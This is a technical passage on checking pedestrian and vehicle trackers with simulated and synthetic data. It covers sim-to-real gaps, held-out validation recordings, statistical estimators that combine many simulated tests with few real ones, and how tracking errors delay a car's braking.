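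In *A Study of Using Synthetic Data for Effective Association Knowledge Learning* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues measured how translating synthetic images into a realistic style affects tracking when the images are used for training rather than testing. They trained the part of a tracker that links boxes across frames on synthetic pedestrians, once as rendered and once after translation by a network. With the translated images, MOTA on real MOT17 videos fell from 64.1 to 63.7, IDF1 fell from 68.9 to 68.2, and identity switches rose from 551 to 604. One possible reason is that a network that redraws each picture of a person separately can change that person's coat slightly from frame to frame.

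Before using translated video in a test, a developer can check that each object's outline matches the engine's mask and that its appearance descriptor varies no more between frames than it did before translation. People should also look at a random sample, because the software that finds the outlines makes mistakes.

### Using reconstructed and generated scenes

Scenes reconstructed from a real drive are closer to reality than most hand-built ones, but Lindström and colleagues found that detectors differ widely in how well they handle them. A team that switches from a game engine to reconstruction therefore has to measure the gap again for its own tracker.

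*Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) tried to isolate the error from reconstruction. It replayed 50 short drives in which the car followed another vehicle or another vehicle cut in. In one version, the driving software received perception results from the real drive, so it didn't have to interpret images. In the other, it ran its own perception on the reconstructed scene. The study compared how far the car drifted from its real path in the two versions and found the difference small relative to the average distances of 110 and 180 metres.

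This is useful evidence that the rendered images didn't disrupt the driving in those 50 clips, but it is weaker evidence about tracking, because a tracker can lose a pedestrian on the pavement without affecting the car's path. The vehicle that matters most in both kinds of scenario is also close and easy to see.

In the 2026 study by Safaei and colleagues, described earlier, generated images matched real ones rather poorly. When a fixed model marked the drivable areas in real images and in synthetic images from the baseline generator, the marked areas overlapped by only 0.38 on average.

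#### A generator tuned on the model's own evidence

Safaei and colleagues also tried to improve the generator by training nine more versions with the model under test as a guide. Three received a penalty when the model's output differed between the real and synthetic images. Three received one based on decisive-feature fidelity, which compares the parts of each image that determine the output. The last three had a further penalty based on types of object, such as road or sky. The researchers kept the model fixed, so only the simulator changed.

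None of the nine versions matched the model's decisive evidence significantly better than the baseline did after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The most favourable effect was about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 96 pairs, the confidence intervals extended up to a quarter of a standard deviation either way, so the experiment can't rule out a small benefit.

An earlier study by the same group reported an improvement. It adjusted the generator with a lightweight calibrator, while the later study retrained the generator's weights. The two studies also used different test protocols, so the researchers can't say which change explains the difference in results. The later study also shortened the evidence calculation during training to save computation.

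The three versions guided by the steering model failed visibly, with average pixel errors of 0.28 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 for the baseline. Yet the one with the largest pixel error had the best agreement of all ten generators on drivable road, at 0.58, and also on lane lines. A developer who chose a generator by output agreement alone would have picked it.

### Training the tracker on synthetic scenes

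**Domain randomisation** varies the light, weather, texture and clothing in training scenes so widely that a real street is just one more variation for the network. Individual scenes don't have to be realistic.

MOTSynth, the large pedestrian dataset made in Grand Theft Auto V, provides good evidence that variety matters more than volume. Fabbri and colleagues trained a detector twice on the same number of synthetic images. When the images came from many different clips, the detector's average precision on the real MOT17 videos was 76.8, about the same as after training on COCO, a large collection of real photographs. When they took more images from each of fewer clips, average precision was 70.

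They also compared part of MOTSynth with an older dataset built from the same 128 scene scripts but with less varied pedestrians. The more varied pedestrians raised the scores of two detectors by about 9 and 10 points but raised a third's by less than 2, so the benefit depends on the detector.

Pre-training on synthetic scenes and then fine-tuning on real ones usually works better than either alone. In Virtual KITTI, an early example from 2016, Gaidon and colleagues tested two trackers, and both did best with this combination. The first tracker's MOTA rose from 71.9% with real training alone to 76.7%, mostly because it found more cars, with recall rising from 76.5% to 81.1%. The second tracker's MOTA rose by only 0.6 points, and the share of cars it followed for at least 80% of the time fell from 60.7% to 51.7%. The researchers had to stop fine-tuning at the right moment because, with only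 five real videos, the network soon began to overfit.

MOTSynth brought the results of training only on synthetic data much closer to those of training on real data. The table shows results on the MOT17 test videos for CenterTrack, a tracker that uses one network to find people and link them across frames.

| Training | MOTA | IDF1 | Identity switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version, trained on real images | 61.5 | 59.6 | 2,583 |
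| MOTSynth only | 59.7 | 52.0 | 6,035 |
| MOTSynth, then MOT17 | 65.1 | 57.9 | 4,377 |

The version with both kinds of training has the highest MOTA, but the original has the highest IDF1 and makes far fewer identity switches. Fabbri and colleagues conclude that synthetic data can replace real data on MOT17, which fits the detection results better than this tracker's identity results. Another tracker, Tracktor, scored higher on both measures when trained on MOTSynth alone than when trained on COCO and MOT17. On the much denser MOT20 videos, however, fine-tuning on real crowds raised Tracktor's MOTA from 43.7 to 56.5, probably because MOTSynth has few scenes that crowded.

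#### Learning to link boxes

The association step seems to transfer from simulation more easily than detection. Liu and colleagues built an engine called MOTX and set its camera views, walking speeds and crowd densities to roughly match the MOT15, MOT16 and MOT17 videos. They trained only the association network and left the appearance network, which had already been trained on real data, unchanged. The table shows results for one tracker on the MOT17 test videos.

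| Training data for association | MOTA | IDF1 | Identity switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, MOT17 | 58.8 | 61.7 | 1,185 |
| Synthetic, MOTX | 58.4 | 61.0 | 1,214 |
| Real, MOT15 | 57.9 | 58.7 | 1,481 |

Synthetic video with the right kind of movement worked almost as well as real video from MOT17, and better than real video from MOT15. The comparison with MOT17 is demanding because, as Liu and colleagues note, its training and test videos come from the same locations.

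Among networks trained on movement alone, without appearance information, the one trained on synthetic video made about half as many identity switches as the one trained on real video. But the simulated movement has to match that in the real video. On real videos with low frame rates, where people move a long way between frames, lowering the simulated walking speed used in training from 4 metres per second to 1 raised identity switches from 14.2 to 28.6. Training on video from a high surveillance camera also transferred poorly to video from a low one, and vice versa.

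Later studies of other perception tasks also found that real data help. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) trained traffic detectors for event cameras on mixtures of real and simulated recordings, and performance rose almost linearly with the share of real data. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) found that a small number of real images narrowed the gap in lane perception. In the same study, 100 people rated the simulated images almost as natural as real ones (3.89 against 3.98), so human ratings of realism can't replace testing the model.

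### Trackers that adapt during use

A tracker can also change after deployment. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model to the data it meets in use, without any labels. *DOME* (2026) groups the existing methods into three families:

- Some push the model towards more confident predictions.
- Some keep a typical example of each category and pull new features towards it.
- Some train the model to give the same answer for altered versions of the same image.

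Most of these methods train the model on its own predictions, which may be wrong. If a tracker swaps two pedestrians' identities with high confidence, training on that output could raise its confidence in the mistake.

DARTH, the 2023 method by Segu and colleagues, was an early version for tracking. One of its tests moved a tracker from the synthetic SHIFT videos to the real BDD100K videos. DARTH updates both the detector and the appearance descriptor while the tracker runs. The detector learns to be consistent across versions of an image, and the descriptor learns to recognise the same patch of an image and tell it apart from others. Guo and colleagues point out that such updates take a lot of computation, and that noisy data can make the model unstable or cause it to forget what it learned in training.

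Their own method, published in 2026, leaves the network's weights unchanged and adds two memories, one for recently seen objects and a long-term one for objects from all the videos processed so far. When a new object resembles a stored one that was identified confidently, the match counts toward that identity. If the stored object's identity was uncertain, the match counts against its candidate identities. The long-term memory then corrects the result in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the network's original probability for an identity. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.05 at p = 0.95, so the memory has much more influence when the network's prediction was uncertain.

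*Calibrating Track-Query Updates at Test Time for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) addresses a different weakness. Some transformer trackers represent each object as a list of numbers, called a query, which they update from frame to frame, and an error in one update can spread to the next. The method corrects the update before the tracker passes it on, and doesn't assume conditions have changed since training.

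Developers can also leave the networks unchanged and adjust only the settings around them. Davila and colleagues used a vision-language model to inspect pictures of a tracker's output and suggest new thresholds. On MOT20, this recovered about two thirds of the HOTA that the tracker had lost by using settings tuned on MOT17. The model made no change when it found no clear fault, whereas a more conventional search, which optimised a substitute score calculated without labels, sometimes made good settings worse.

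#### Testing a tracker that keeps changing

Adaptation makes it harder to compare a tracker's performance on matched real and synthetic scenes, because the tracker adapts to the real video in one run and to the synthetic video in the other. The developer is then comparing two different trackers, and a small difference in their scores may only show that the tracker can adapt to the simulator.

If the tracker has a long-term memory, its score can also depend on which clips it saw first. The developer should therefore save the tracker's state at the start of each test and restore it before the next one. To predict performance on the street, the developer can let the tracker adapt to real footage, freeze it, and run it on both videos of each pair. This tests only one state of the tracker. Testing the adaptation itself requires long real recordings, with labels that the tracker never sees.

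### Why the recordings used for tuning can't validate the simulator

If a developer adjusts a simulator until it agrees with certain recordings, that agreement is little evidence that it will agree with the next one. With one adjustable fog setting and one foggy clip, the developer can nearly always find a fog density that reproduces the tracker's score on the real clip, even if the simulated fog looks nothing like real fog.

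Choosing among many versions has the same effect. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a simulator, each with a true gap of 5 points. The team measures the gap on a small set of recordings, where chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best-looking version will show a gap of only about 1.3 points. On new recordings its gap will be about 5 again, because the low measurement was due to chance. The tuned tracker settings in the Virtual KITTI comparison, discussed earlier, raise a related problem.

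Lambertenghi and colleagues separate the real data used to build a method from the real data used to evaluate it. *CaLiV* (2025) is a small-scale example. It works out how lidars are mounted on a vehicle as the vehicle drives past a target. In the real-world experiment, the researchers added a second target, left it out of the calculation, and checked the result against it.

The data used for checking must differ enough from the calibration data to reveal a mistake. Neighbouring frames from one drive are nearly identical, so splitting them between the two sets makes the check almost useless. Safaei and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on two street scenes that the generators had not seen in training, but describe this as a limited check because both scenes belong to the same Virtual KITTI collection.

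### A procedure with separate recordings

1. **Divide the real recordings before building anything.** One set is for calibrating the simulator and the other for checking it. Each location and each day of recording should belong to only one set, and both sets should cover the operating conditions. If the team also trains or tunes the tracker on real video, that video needs a third set.
2. **Write down the largest acceptable gap** for each score and condition, along with the labelling rules.
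3. **Calibrate the simulator.** The team uses laboratory measurements of the sensor first, then the calibration recordings, and can repeat this step as often as it likes.
4. **Freeze the simulator and the tracker**, including all settings, 3D models and translation networks.
5. **Copy the checking recordings into the simulator.** The team has to take the paths of the cars and people from these recordings, which is fine because those are inputs to the test. It should set the light and weather from measurements or by a written rule, and never by looking at the tracker's score.
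6. **Run the tracker on each pair and calculate the gap**, with an interval that treats each recording as one observation.
7. **If the gap is too large, find the cause and start again with new checking recordings.** The old ones can join the calibration set, but once they have guided a repair, they can no longer provide an independent check.

The number of checking recordings determines how small a gap the team can demonstrate. If the gap varies between recordings with a standard deviation of 3 points, 12 recordings give a 95% interval that extends about 1.9 points either side of the measured average. To show that the gap is under 2 points, that average would have to be almost zero. With 30 recordings, the interval shrinks to about 1.1 points either side, so the average could be up to about 0.9 points from zero.

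The last step is expensive, so a team may prefer to divide the recordings it reserves for checking into several batches at the start and open one batch per attempt. It should report every attempt, because a simulator that passes only on the fifth batch has weaker support than one that passes on the first.

### When to repeat the check

A check applies to one sensor, one version of the tracker and one set of operating conditions.

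| Change | What to recalibrate | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New camera, lens or mounting position | The sensor model, from new measurements | The gap, on recordings from the new sensor |
| New tracker weights or settings | Nothing in the simulator | The gap, by running the new version on the existing pairs |
| New region | Roads, vehicles, clothing, light and the way people move | The gap, on recordings from that region |
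| New renderer, 3D models or translation network | Any parameter that the change affects | The gap, after rendering the existing pairs again |

A team needs to recheck the gap between simulated and real scores for each new version of the tracker, even when the simulator hasn't changed. In the fog tests by Wang and colleagues, retraining the camera detector brought its simulated and real scores closer together. Retraining can also widen the gap, so a team can't assume that a small gap will stay small.

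A new region can differ in how people move as well as in how it looks. Liu and colleagues found that modest errors in simulated walking speed did little harm to training, but large errors caused many identity switches. A team that moves its test from a quiet suburb to a busy market should measure how fast people walk and how often they stop before it renders anything.

Existing pairs lose some of their value with each use. If engineers see the results for every release and keep the changes that improve them, they are slowly tuning the system to those recordings. The team can limit this by showing the engineers only whether the release passed, and by replacing part of the checking set each year.

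## Estimating real-world reliability from many simulated and few real tests

A team with a well-checked simulator may still have only a hundred labelled real recordings, alongside thousands of simulated results. It wants to estimate how well the tracker works on real streets in general, with a margin of error. The simulated results can shrink that margin by an amount that depends on how closely simulated and real scores correlate, but they barely help with rare failures.

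### What simulation proves on its own

Suppose a tracker gets through 3,000 independent simulated scenes without losing a nearby pedestrian for more than a second. If its failure rate in such scenes were q, the chance of 3,000 successes would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when q is about 0.1%, so we can say with 95% confidence that the simulated failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. For other numbers of scenes with no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of scenes.

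*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) gives a version of the bound that allows for failures. It is the highest failure rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. One failure in 3,000 scenes raises the bound to 0.16%, and three failures raise it to 0.26%.

They also show that choosing the best of several candidates requires a correction, because the best result may be due to luck. The simplest correction divides the permitted error by the number of candidates. With five trackers, each bound must then hold with 99% confidence, and 3,000 scenes without a failure give an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure rate.

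The scenes have to be independent random draws. If a team makes 30 slight variations of each of 100 street layouts, its 3,000 scenes may give little more information than 100 independent ones. Even with perfect sampling, the bound applies only to the simulator. The same tracker might fail in 5% of real scenes because real pedestrians stop behind vans and the simulated ones don't.

### Adding the gap

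The step from simulation to reality looks simple:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + gap

The gap here is the largest amount by which the real rate could exceed the simulated rate. Simulations contain no information about how often real results differ from simulated ones, so the gap has to be estimated from real tests or assumed, however many simulations are run.

One way to measure the gap between simulation and reality is to test the tracker on real recordings and on synthetic copies of them. Whenever the tracker fails on a real recording, it either fails or passes on the copy. Its real failure rate therefore can't exceed its simulated failure rate plus the rate at which it fails on a real recording but passes on the copy.

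Suppose a team has 100 pairs and finds no such case. By the rule above, the rate of such cases is at most about 3%, so the real failure rate is at most about 3.1%. But if the tracker passed all 100 real recordings, those recordings alone show that the failure rate is at most about 3%, so the 3,000 simulated scenes add nothing. The combined claim is even slightly weaker, because two bounds that each hold with 95% confidence are guaranteed to hold together with only 90% confidence.

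### Assuming a gap

The main bounds of Vincent and colleagues assume that the simulator represents reality exactly. They acknowledge that this is never quite true, so they also provide bounds that allow for a specified difference between simulation and reality. In the simplest case, if a developer assumes that the real failure rate is at most 0.4 percentage points higher than the simulated one, a bound of 0.1% in simulation becomes a bound of 0.5% in reality.

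The simulated data provide no evidence for the figure of 0.4. Chen and Weng (2026) point out in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* that the bound is valid only if the assumed gap is correct, and that choosing the gap cautiously makes the bound looser.

A "certified" result can still depend on an assumption of this kind. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, bound the gap between a simple mathematical model of a robot and a detailed simulator. They compare the two at many sampled states and fit a function that lies above all the differences, then add margins for the states between the samples and for the limited number of runs. Their method allows for randomness, which matters because a controller designed with an earlier method that ignored it caused collisions in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs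 of a small wheeled robot. But the bound uses no real-world data. It assumes that the detailed simulator closely approximates reality, and a tracker developer needs to find out whether it does.

### Correcting a few real tests with many simulated ones

Simulation can improve an estimate of an average score more than it can improve a bound on failures. A team that tests 100 real sequences may happen to pick easy ones, and the simulator can help correct for this. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a control variate, which is a measurement that is easy to collect and correlates with one that is harder to collect. The method needs n matched pairs of real and simulated tests, plus k further simulated tests of situations drawn from the same conditions.

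Here is an invented example. A tracker averages a HOTA of 62 on 100 real sequences and 68 on their simulated copies. On simulated copies of 10,000 other sequences from the same streets, it averages 66. The 100 sequences were therefore probably easier than usual, and the real average should come down a little:

estimate = real average − β × (simulated average on the pairs − simulated average on the extra scenes)

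The simulator scores the tracker 6 points too high on the paired tests, but a constant error does not affect the estimate, because the formula uses only the difference between two simulated averages and the error cancels.

The multiplier β determines the size of the correction. Let F be the real score of a sequence and G its simulated score. The variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) is:

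Var = [Var(F) − 2β Cov(F, G) + β² Var(G)] / n + β² Var(G) / k

The first part is the uncertainty from the pairs and the second is the uncertainty from the extra simulations. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the best multiplier:

β = k/(k + n) × Cov(F, G) / Var(G)

Substituting this back gives:

Var = Var(F)/n × (1 − ρ² k/(k + n))

Here ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores. Var(F)/n is the variance when only the real tests are used, so the bracketed term shows how much the simulations reduce it.

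With n = 100, k = 10,000 and ρ² = 0.5, the bracket is 0.505, and the 100 real tests give an estimate about as precise as 198 real tests would without simulation. If the real scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the simulated ones 12, β is 0.875 and the estimate is 60.2. The 95% margin of error shrinks from ±2.9 points to ±2.1.

The table shows how many real tests 100 pairs are worth under other conditions.

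| ρ² (and ρ) | 1,000 extra simulations | 10,000 extra simulations | Unlimited simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 (0.30) | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| 0.25 (0.50) | 129 | 133 | 133 |
| 0.50 (0.71) | 183 | 198 | 200 |
| 0.81 (0.90) | 379 | 505 | 526 |
| 0.90 (0.95) | 550 | 918 | 1,000 |

At ρ² = 0.5, even unlimited simulation can at most double the effective number of real tests. A tenfold increase requires ρ² = 0.9. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 simulations at ρ² = 0.5 adds only as much information as 15 more real tests, so the team would gain more by making the simulator more predictive.

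This correlation is across sequences for a single tracker, whereas the earlier rank correlations were across trackers. A simulator could rank ten trackers perfectly and still be poor at predicting which streets one of them will perform badly on.

### Results from real driving

Luo and colleagues tested Sim2Val on real driving logs and a simulator that reconstructs the recorded scenes. They measured how close the car came to another vehicle and how far it strayed from the centre of its lane. At intersections, with 138 pairs and 781 extra simulations, the variance fell by 82.9% for the first measure and 81.7% for the second. On curved roads, with 75 pairs and 423 extra simulations, it fell by 69.5% and 74.3%.

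For the closest distance at intersections, combining the 138 real tests with simulations gave about the same precision as 807 real tests alone. The estimate moved from 10.6 to 9.6, and its standard error fell from about 1.0 to 0.4. Each pair had fewer than six extra simulations, so even a perfect correlation could have reduced the variance by only 85%. More simulations would probably have helped, unlike in the example with ρ² = 0.5.

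The correlation between real and simulated scores was above 0.9 for both measures. One likely reason is that the simulator rebuilt the recorded scenes, so the surrounding traffic was much the same in both. A tracker's score also depends on small details of the image, such as how much of a pedestrian shows behind a van, so it may be harder to predict.

When the correlation is weak, Luo and colleagues train a small network to predict the real score from the simulated score and features of the scene, then use the prediction as the control variate. In one test, they used a simulation in which other road users follow fixed paths to estimate the results of one that takes more compute, in which road users react. The simple method reduced the variance by up to 22%, and the learned prediction reduced it by up to 35%. However, pairs used to train the network can't also be used in the estimate.

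In a test of a four-legged robot, a poor simulator contributed little. The correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07 over 200 pairs, and 400 extra simulations reduced the variance of the estimate by 0.3%. Training the network on 40 of the pairs brought the total reduction to 6%. The paper equates this with 38% more real tests, but variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so a 6% reduction is worth only about 6% more real tests.

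### Prediction-powered inference

Sim2Val's intervals rest on a variance estimated from the pairs, and with few pairs that estimate can be too low. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present a method called SureSim whose intervals are valid for any number of real tests, provided the score has known limits. It uses prediction-powered inference, a technique for combining a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions:

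1. Draw a large number of situations at random from those the robot will face, and build a simulated copy of each.
2. Run the robot in every copy.
3. Choose a few of the situations at random and run the real test in those too.
4. Subtract the simulated score from the real one in each of these pairs and average the differences. This average is called the rectifier.
5. Add the rectifier to the average of all the simulated scores.

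If the simulated scores average 0.80 and the rectifier is −0.12, the estimate is 0.68. This is nearly the same as Sim2Val's formula with β fixed at 1. Fixing β can make the combined estimate less precise than one from the real tests alone. If real and simulated scores vary equally, this happens when their correlation is below 0.5, because the differences between them then vary more than the real scores do.

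Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items, using 60 paired tests and 90% confidence intervals. In the first experiment, the correlation was 0.72, and up to 700 extra simulations narrowed the interval's width from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. SureSim reached that width with over 25% fewer real tests than would have been needed without simulation. For a second robot policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was over 20%. When the researchers left out one of that policy's starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation didn't help.

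Running more simulations can't shrink the interval indefinitely, because the rectifier comes from only 60 pairs. In a check that reused the same simulated objects to reach 50,000 simulations, the interval stopped shrinking within the first 5,000.

They also compared the method with Sim2Val's, using one simulator in place of reality so that they could estimate the true average from a large held-out sample. The results suggested that Sim2Val's intervals could miss the true average more often as the number of simulations grew, so a narrower interval from Sim2Val is not necessarily better.

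To make the simulation more predictive, Badithela and colleagues ran each copy from 20 slightly different starting positions and averaged the results. A tracker developer could do something similar by rendering each copy with small random changes in camera position. Elmquist and colleagues found that shifts of about a centimetre can noticeably change a detector's result on a single object.

### Estimates without matched pairs

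Building a copy of every scene is expensive, and sometimes nobody knows the exact positions needed to build one. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the copy with a neural network that predicts the real score from features of the scene. The network can learn from data on older software versions, from other regions or from simulators. The estimate is the network's average prediction over many untested scenes from the place of use, corrected by its average error on the real tests there. Even a badly biased network doesn't bias the estimate, as long as the team measures the network's errors on tests that weren't used to train it.

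In one experiment, researchers took a driving policy trained in the United States and evaluated it in Germany. Using earlier American results and 86,848 untested German scenes reduced the variance of their estimate by 15–20%, so 100 tests gave as precise an estimate as 118 to 125 tests would have without the extra data.

In another experiment, they estimated the performance of a new version of the policy from 200 tests, combined with 1,000 results from each of five earlier versions. Adding the earlier results reduced the variance of the estimate by 38.4%, making it about as precise as an estimate from 325 tests of the new version alone. The "real" score came from a detailed simulation, so it is uncertain whether the gain would be as large on a road.

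The approach could suit tracking well because a team often has plenty of unlabelled video from the streets where its system will work, and labelling it is the main expense. A network might learn to predict a sequence's score from the number of people, the light and the tracker's confidence. X4Val's intervals rely on a large-sample approximation, so they are less trustworthy with only a few labelled sequences.

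### Betting against candidate averages

Intervals that are valid for small samples can be very wide. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard method for scores between 0 and 1, gives a 95% margin of ±0.25 after 30 tests and ±0.14 after 100. Chen and Weng use simulators to get narrower intervals, which they call performance certificates, without treating simulated results as evidence.

Their method tests every possible value of the real average by betting imaginary money against it:

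1. Each simulator in a collection predicts the mean and variance of the real score.
2. For each candidate average, the method starts with a wealth of 1.
3. Before each real test, it combines the simulators' predictions, giving more weight to those that fitted the earlier real results. It then sets a stake against every candidate. The stake is larger when the prediction is far from the candidate and smaller when the prediction is uncertain.
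4. After the test, it multiplies the wealth for each candidate by 1 + stake × (real score − candidate).
5. It rejects a candidate once the wealth reaches 20. The certificate runs from the lowest remaining candidate to the highest.

Suppose each real sequence is a pass (1) or a failure (0), and the simulators predict a pass rate of 0.8. In its most aggressive form, the method bets 1.2 against a candidate pass rate of 0.5. A pass then multiplies the wealth by 1 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 1.6, and a failure multiplies it by 0.4. If the tracker's true pass rate is 80%, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 16 real tests, and the method rules out 0.5.

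The method also bets against the true average, but those bets are fair because it sets each stake before the result comes in. A gambler making fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting wealth by 20. The method therefore wrongly rejects the true average at most 5% of the time, however bad the simulators are.

If the simulators wrongly predict a pass rate of 0.3, the stake against 0.5 becomes −0.8, and every pass now reduces the wealth. The false candidate takes longer to rule out and the interval is wider, but the interval's guarantee still holds. Unlike the guarantee of an ordinary 95% interval, it also holds at every stage of testing, so the team can check the interval after each real sequence and stop when it is narrow enough.

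Chen and Weng tested the method on artificial data and on three kinds of robot. The certificates were 51.6% ± 16% narrower on average than those from nine other methods. The reduction was 32.26% ± 8% with 30 or fewer real tests, and 10% ± 3% with 10 or fewer. The comparison excludes SureSim, which suited only one of the tasks, and the ordinary t-test, which was occasionally narrower but lacks the certificates' guarantee.

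The simulators' contribution to these results is less clear. The researchers had no simulator for two of the robots and used made-up score distributions instead, so the gain there came from a good betting strategy rather than from simulating the robot. In the humanoid robot test, three variants of a physics simulator did about as well as much larger collections of made-up distributions and narrowed the interval faster at the start. A deliberately biased set of seven distributions still narrowed the certificates by 22.9% on average, but with a spread of 60 points either way.

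An earlier version of the idea, in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026), gives more weight to real results on which the method bet more. It produces a single estimate without an interval. This estimate is more accurate than a plain average only if the weights reduce variance by more than the square of any bias they introduce. Mahboob and colleagues argue that a simulator can be wrong and still useful if it helps predict whether the next result will be high or low.

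### How the methods compare

| Method | Main requirement | Effect of a poor simulator | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed gap (Vincent and colleagues) | A correct limit on the gap | A false bound, if the assumed gap is too small | Any number of simulations, if the assumption holds |
| Sim2Val | Matched pairs | Little or no gain | Approximate with few pairs |
| SureSim (Badithela and colleagues) | Matched pairs and a score with known limits | No gain, or a wider interval | Any number of real tests |
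| X4Val | Real tests and untested scenes from the place of use | Little or no gain | Approximate with few real tests |
| Betting (Chen and Weng) | Real tests and a score with known limits | A wider interval | Any number of real tests, checked at any time |

SureSim and betting are the safer choices for a team with a hundred or fewer labelled sequences. Betting also needs no matched pairs. With several hundred matched pairs and a strong correlation, Sim2Val should make better use of the simulator because its β is adjustable.

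### The tests must represent the place of use

All these methods except the assumed gap need real tests drawn at random from the conditions in which the system will work. Teams often collect difficult or interesting scenes instead. If a team knows how common each condition is in its sample and in use, it can correct for this by weighting the sequences, as in the earlier delivery fleet example.

The extra simulated scenes have to represent the same conditions as the real sequences, so scenes designed to find weaknesses don't belong in this calculation. In the earlier HOTA example, suppose the team had filled its 10,000 extra scenes with fog and crowds, and the tracker averaged 56 on them instead of 66. The formula would treat the 100 real sequences as unusually easy and cut the estimate from 60.2 to 51.5, although nothing about the real street had changed.

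The interval also applies only to the conditions the team sampled. If the fleet moves to another city, or summer turns to winter, the guarantee no longer holds and the team needs new real tests. The old results can still help train a predictor like X4Val's.

### Rare failures

A narrow interval around an average score is weak evidence about rare failures. If a tracker fails badly in one sequence in 10,000, there is a 99% chance that 100 real sequences will contain no such failure. Without a real failure, the team can't estimate the correlation between real and simulated failures. Showing by real tests alone that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 sequences without a failure. Luo and colleagues list such extreme outcomes as future work for both of their methods.

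Vincent and colleagues give a bound on how badly a tracker performs in all but the worst few per cent of cases, and it works for physical tests as well as simulated ones. Suppose a team tests 59 real sequences and the longest time the tracker loses any pedestrian is 2.4 seconds. The team can then claim with 95% confidence that the longest loss is no more than 2.4 seconds in at least 95% of all such sequences. If the claim were false, the chance of all 59 sequences staying within 2.4 seconds would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Making the same claim about 99% of sequences takes 299 tests.

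This sets no limit on how bad the remaining 5% can be. Another of their bounds covers the average of the worst 5%, but it requires a known maximum, such as 30 seconds for a 30-second sequence. It also takes about 600 sequences for the bound to improve on that maximum.

### Counting sequences instead of frames

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent, so each sequence counts as one test, as in the earlier comparisons of matched scenes. Vincent and colleagues also treat a robot's whole run as one test.

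A standard formula shows how much less the separate frames are worth. If each sequence has m frames and the results of two frames from the same sequence have a correlation r, the frames are worth

total frames / (1 + (m − 1) r)

independent ones. With 100 sequences of 1,000 frames each and r = 0.3, the 100,000 frames are worth about 333. A team that treated every frame as a separate test would report a margin of error about 17 times too small. Several sequences from one drive also share the same weather and traffic, so it is safer to use only one from each drive or to count the drive as a single test.

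### Applying the method to a tracker

None of these studies certifies a tracker, but the calculations work for any system that gets one score per test. A team could proceed like this:

1. **Choose a score between 0 and 1 for each sequence**, such as the share of pedestrians within 20 metres that the tracker follows without a loss longer than a second. The team also has to decide what to do with sequences that have no nearby pedestrians. HOTA divided by 100 would work too.
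2. **Draw 2,000 sequences at random** from recordings made in the operating conditions, one per drive. Nobody should have used these recordings to tune the tracker or the simulator.
3. **Choose 100 of them at random** for people to label.
4. **Build synthetic copies of all 2,000 by the same automatic process.** If the team placed the people by hand in the 100 labelled scenes but used software for the rest, the two simulated averages would differ for reasons unrelated to how hard the scenes are.
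5. **Run the frozen tracker** on the 100 labelled recordings and all 2,000 copies, then calculate the estimate and its interval.

The result is an average over sequences, so it can differ from a score that pools the errors of all sequences.

Suppose the tracker averages 0.90 on the 100 recordings, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the correlation with the simulated scores is 0.6. Adding 1,900 extra simulations makes the estimate about as precise as one from 152 recordings alone, and shrinks the margin of error from 0.029 to 0.024. If labelling another 52 recordings costs less than building 2,000 simulated copies, labelling is the better choice.

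A pilot study can help with this decision, but it has to be fairly large. With 30 pairs, a measured correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from about 0.31 to 0.79. Published results are little help. In the Dutch study of KITTI videos and their clones, described earlier, the large detector's real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.90, but with only five scenes the 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.99. The simulator could be anything from useless to excellent.

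## From tracking errors to the behaviour of the whole system

An accurate estimate of a tracker's real-world score is not enough to tell whether the car, drone or robot that relies on it will behave safely. Software called a planner uses the tracks to decide when to brake or turn, and the same tracking error can be harmless in one situation and cause a collision in another.

### How a speed error delays braking

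Suppose a woman is standing on the pavement when a parked van hides her from an approaching car. While hidden, she starts walking towards the road at 1.5 metres per second. The tracker detects her as soon as she reappears and gives her the same identity as before, but its Kalman filter still estimates her speed as zero. Each new frame reduces the difference between the estimate and her true speed by 15%, so after n frames the estimate is 1.5 × (1 − 0.85ⁿ) metres per second.

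The planner brakes only for pedestrians whose estimated speed is at least 1 metre per second. At 10 frames a second, the estimate reaches that speed in the seventh frame, 0.6 seconds after the first. The car is 24 metres from the point where the pedestrian will cross, travelling at 15 metres per second, and brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared.

| Distance travelled | Correct speed at once | Speed 0.6 seconds late |
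|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the speed estimate | 0 m | 9 m |
| Waiting 0.3 seconds for the brakes to respond | 4.5 m | 4.5 m |
| Braking to a stop | 15 m | 15 m |
| Total | 19.5 m | 28.5 m |

With the correct speed, the car stops 4.5 metres short of her, but with the late estimate it reaches the crossing point at about 8 metres per second, or 30 km/h. If she stepped out 2 metres to the side of the car's path, she is in front of the car by then.

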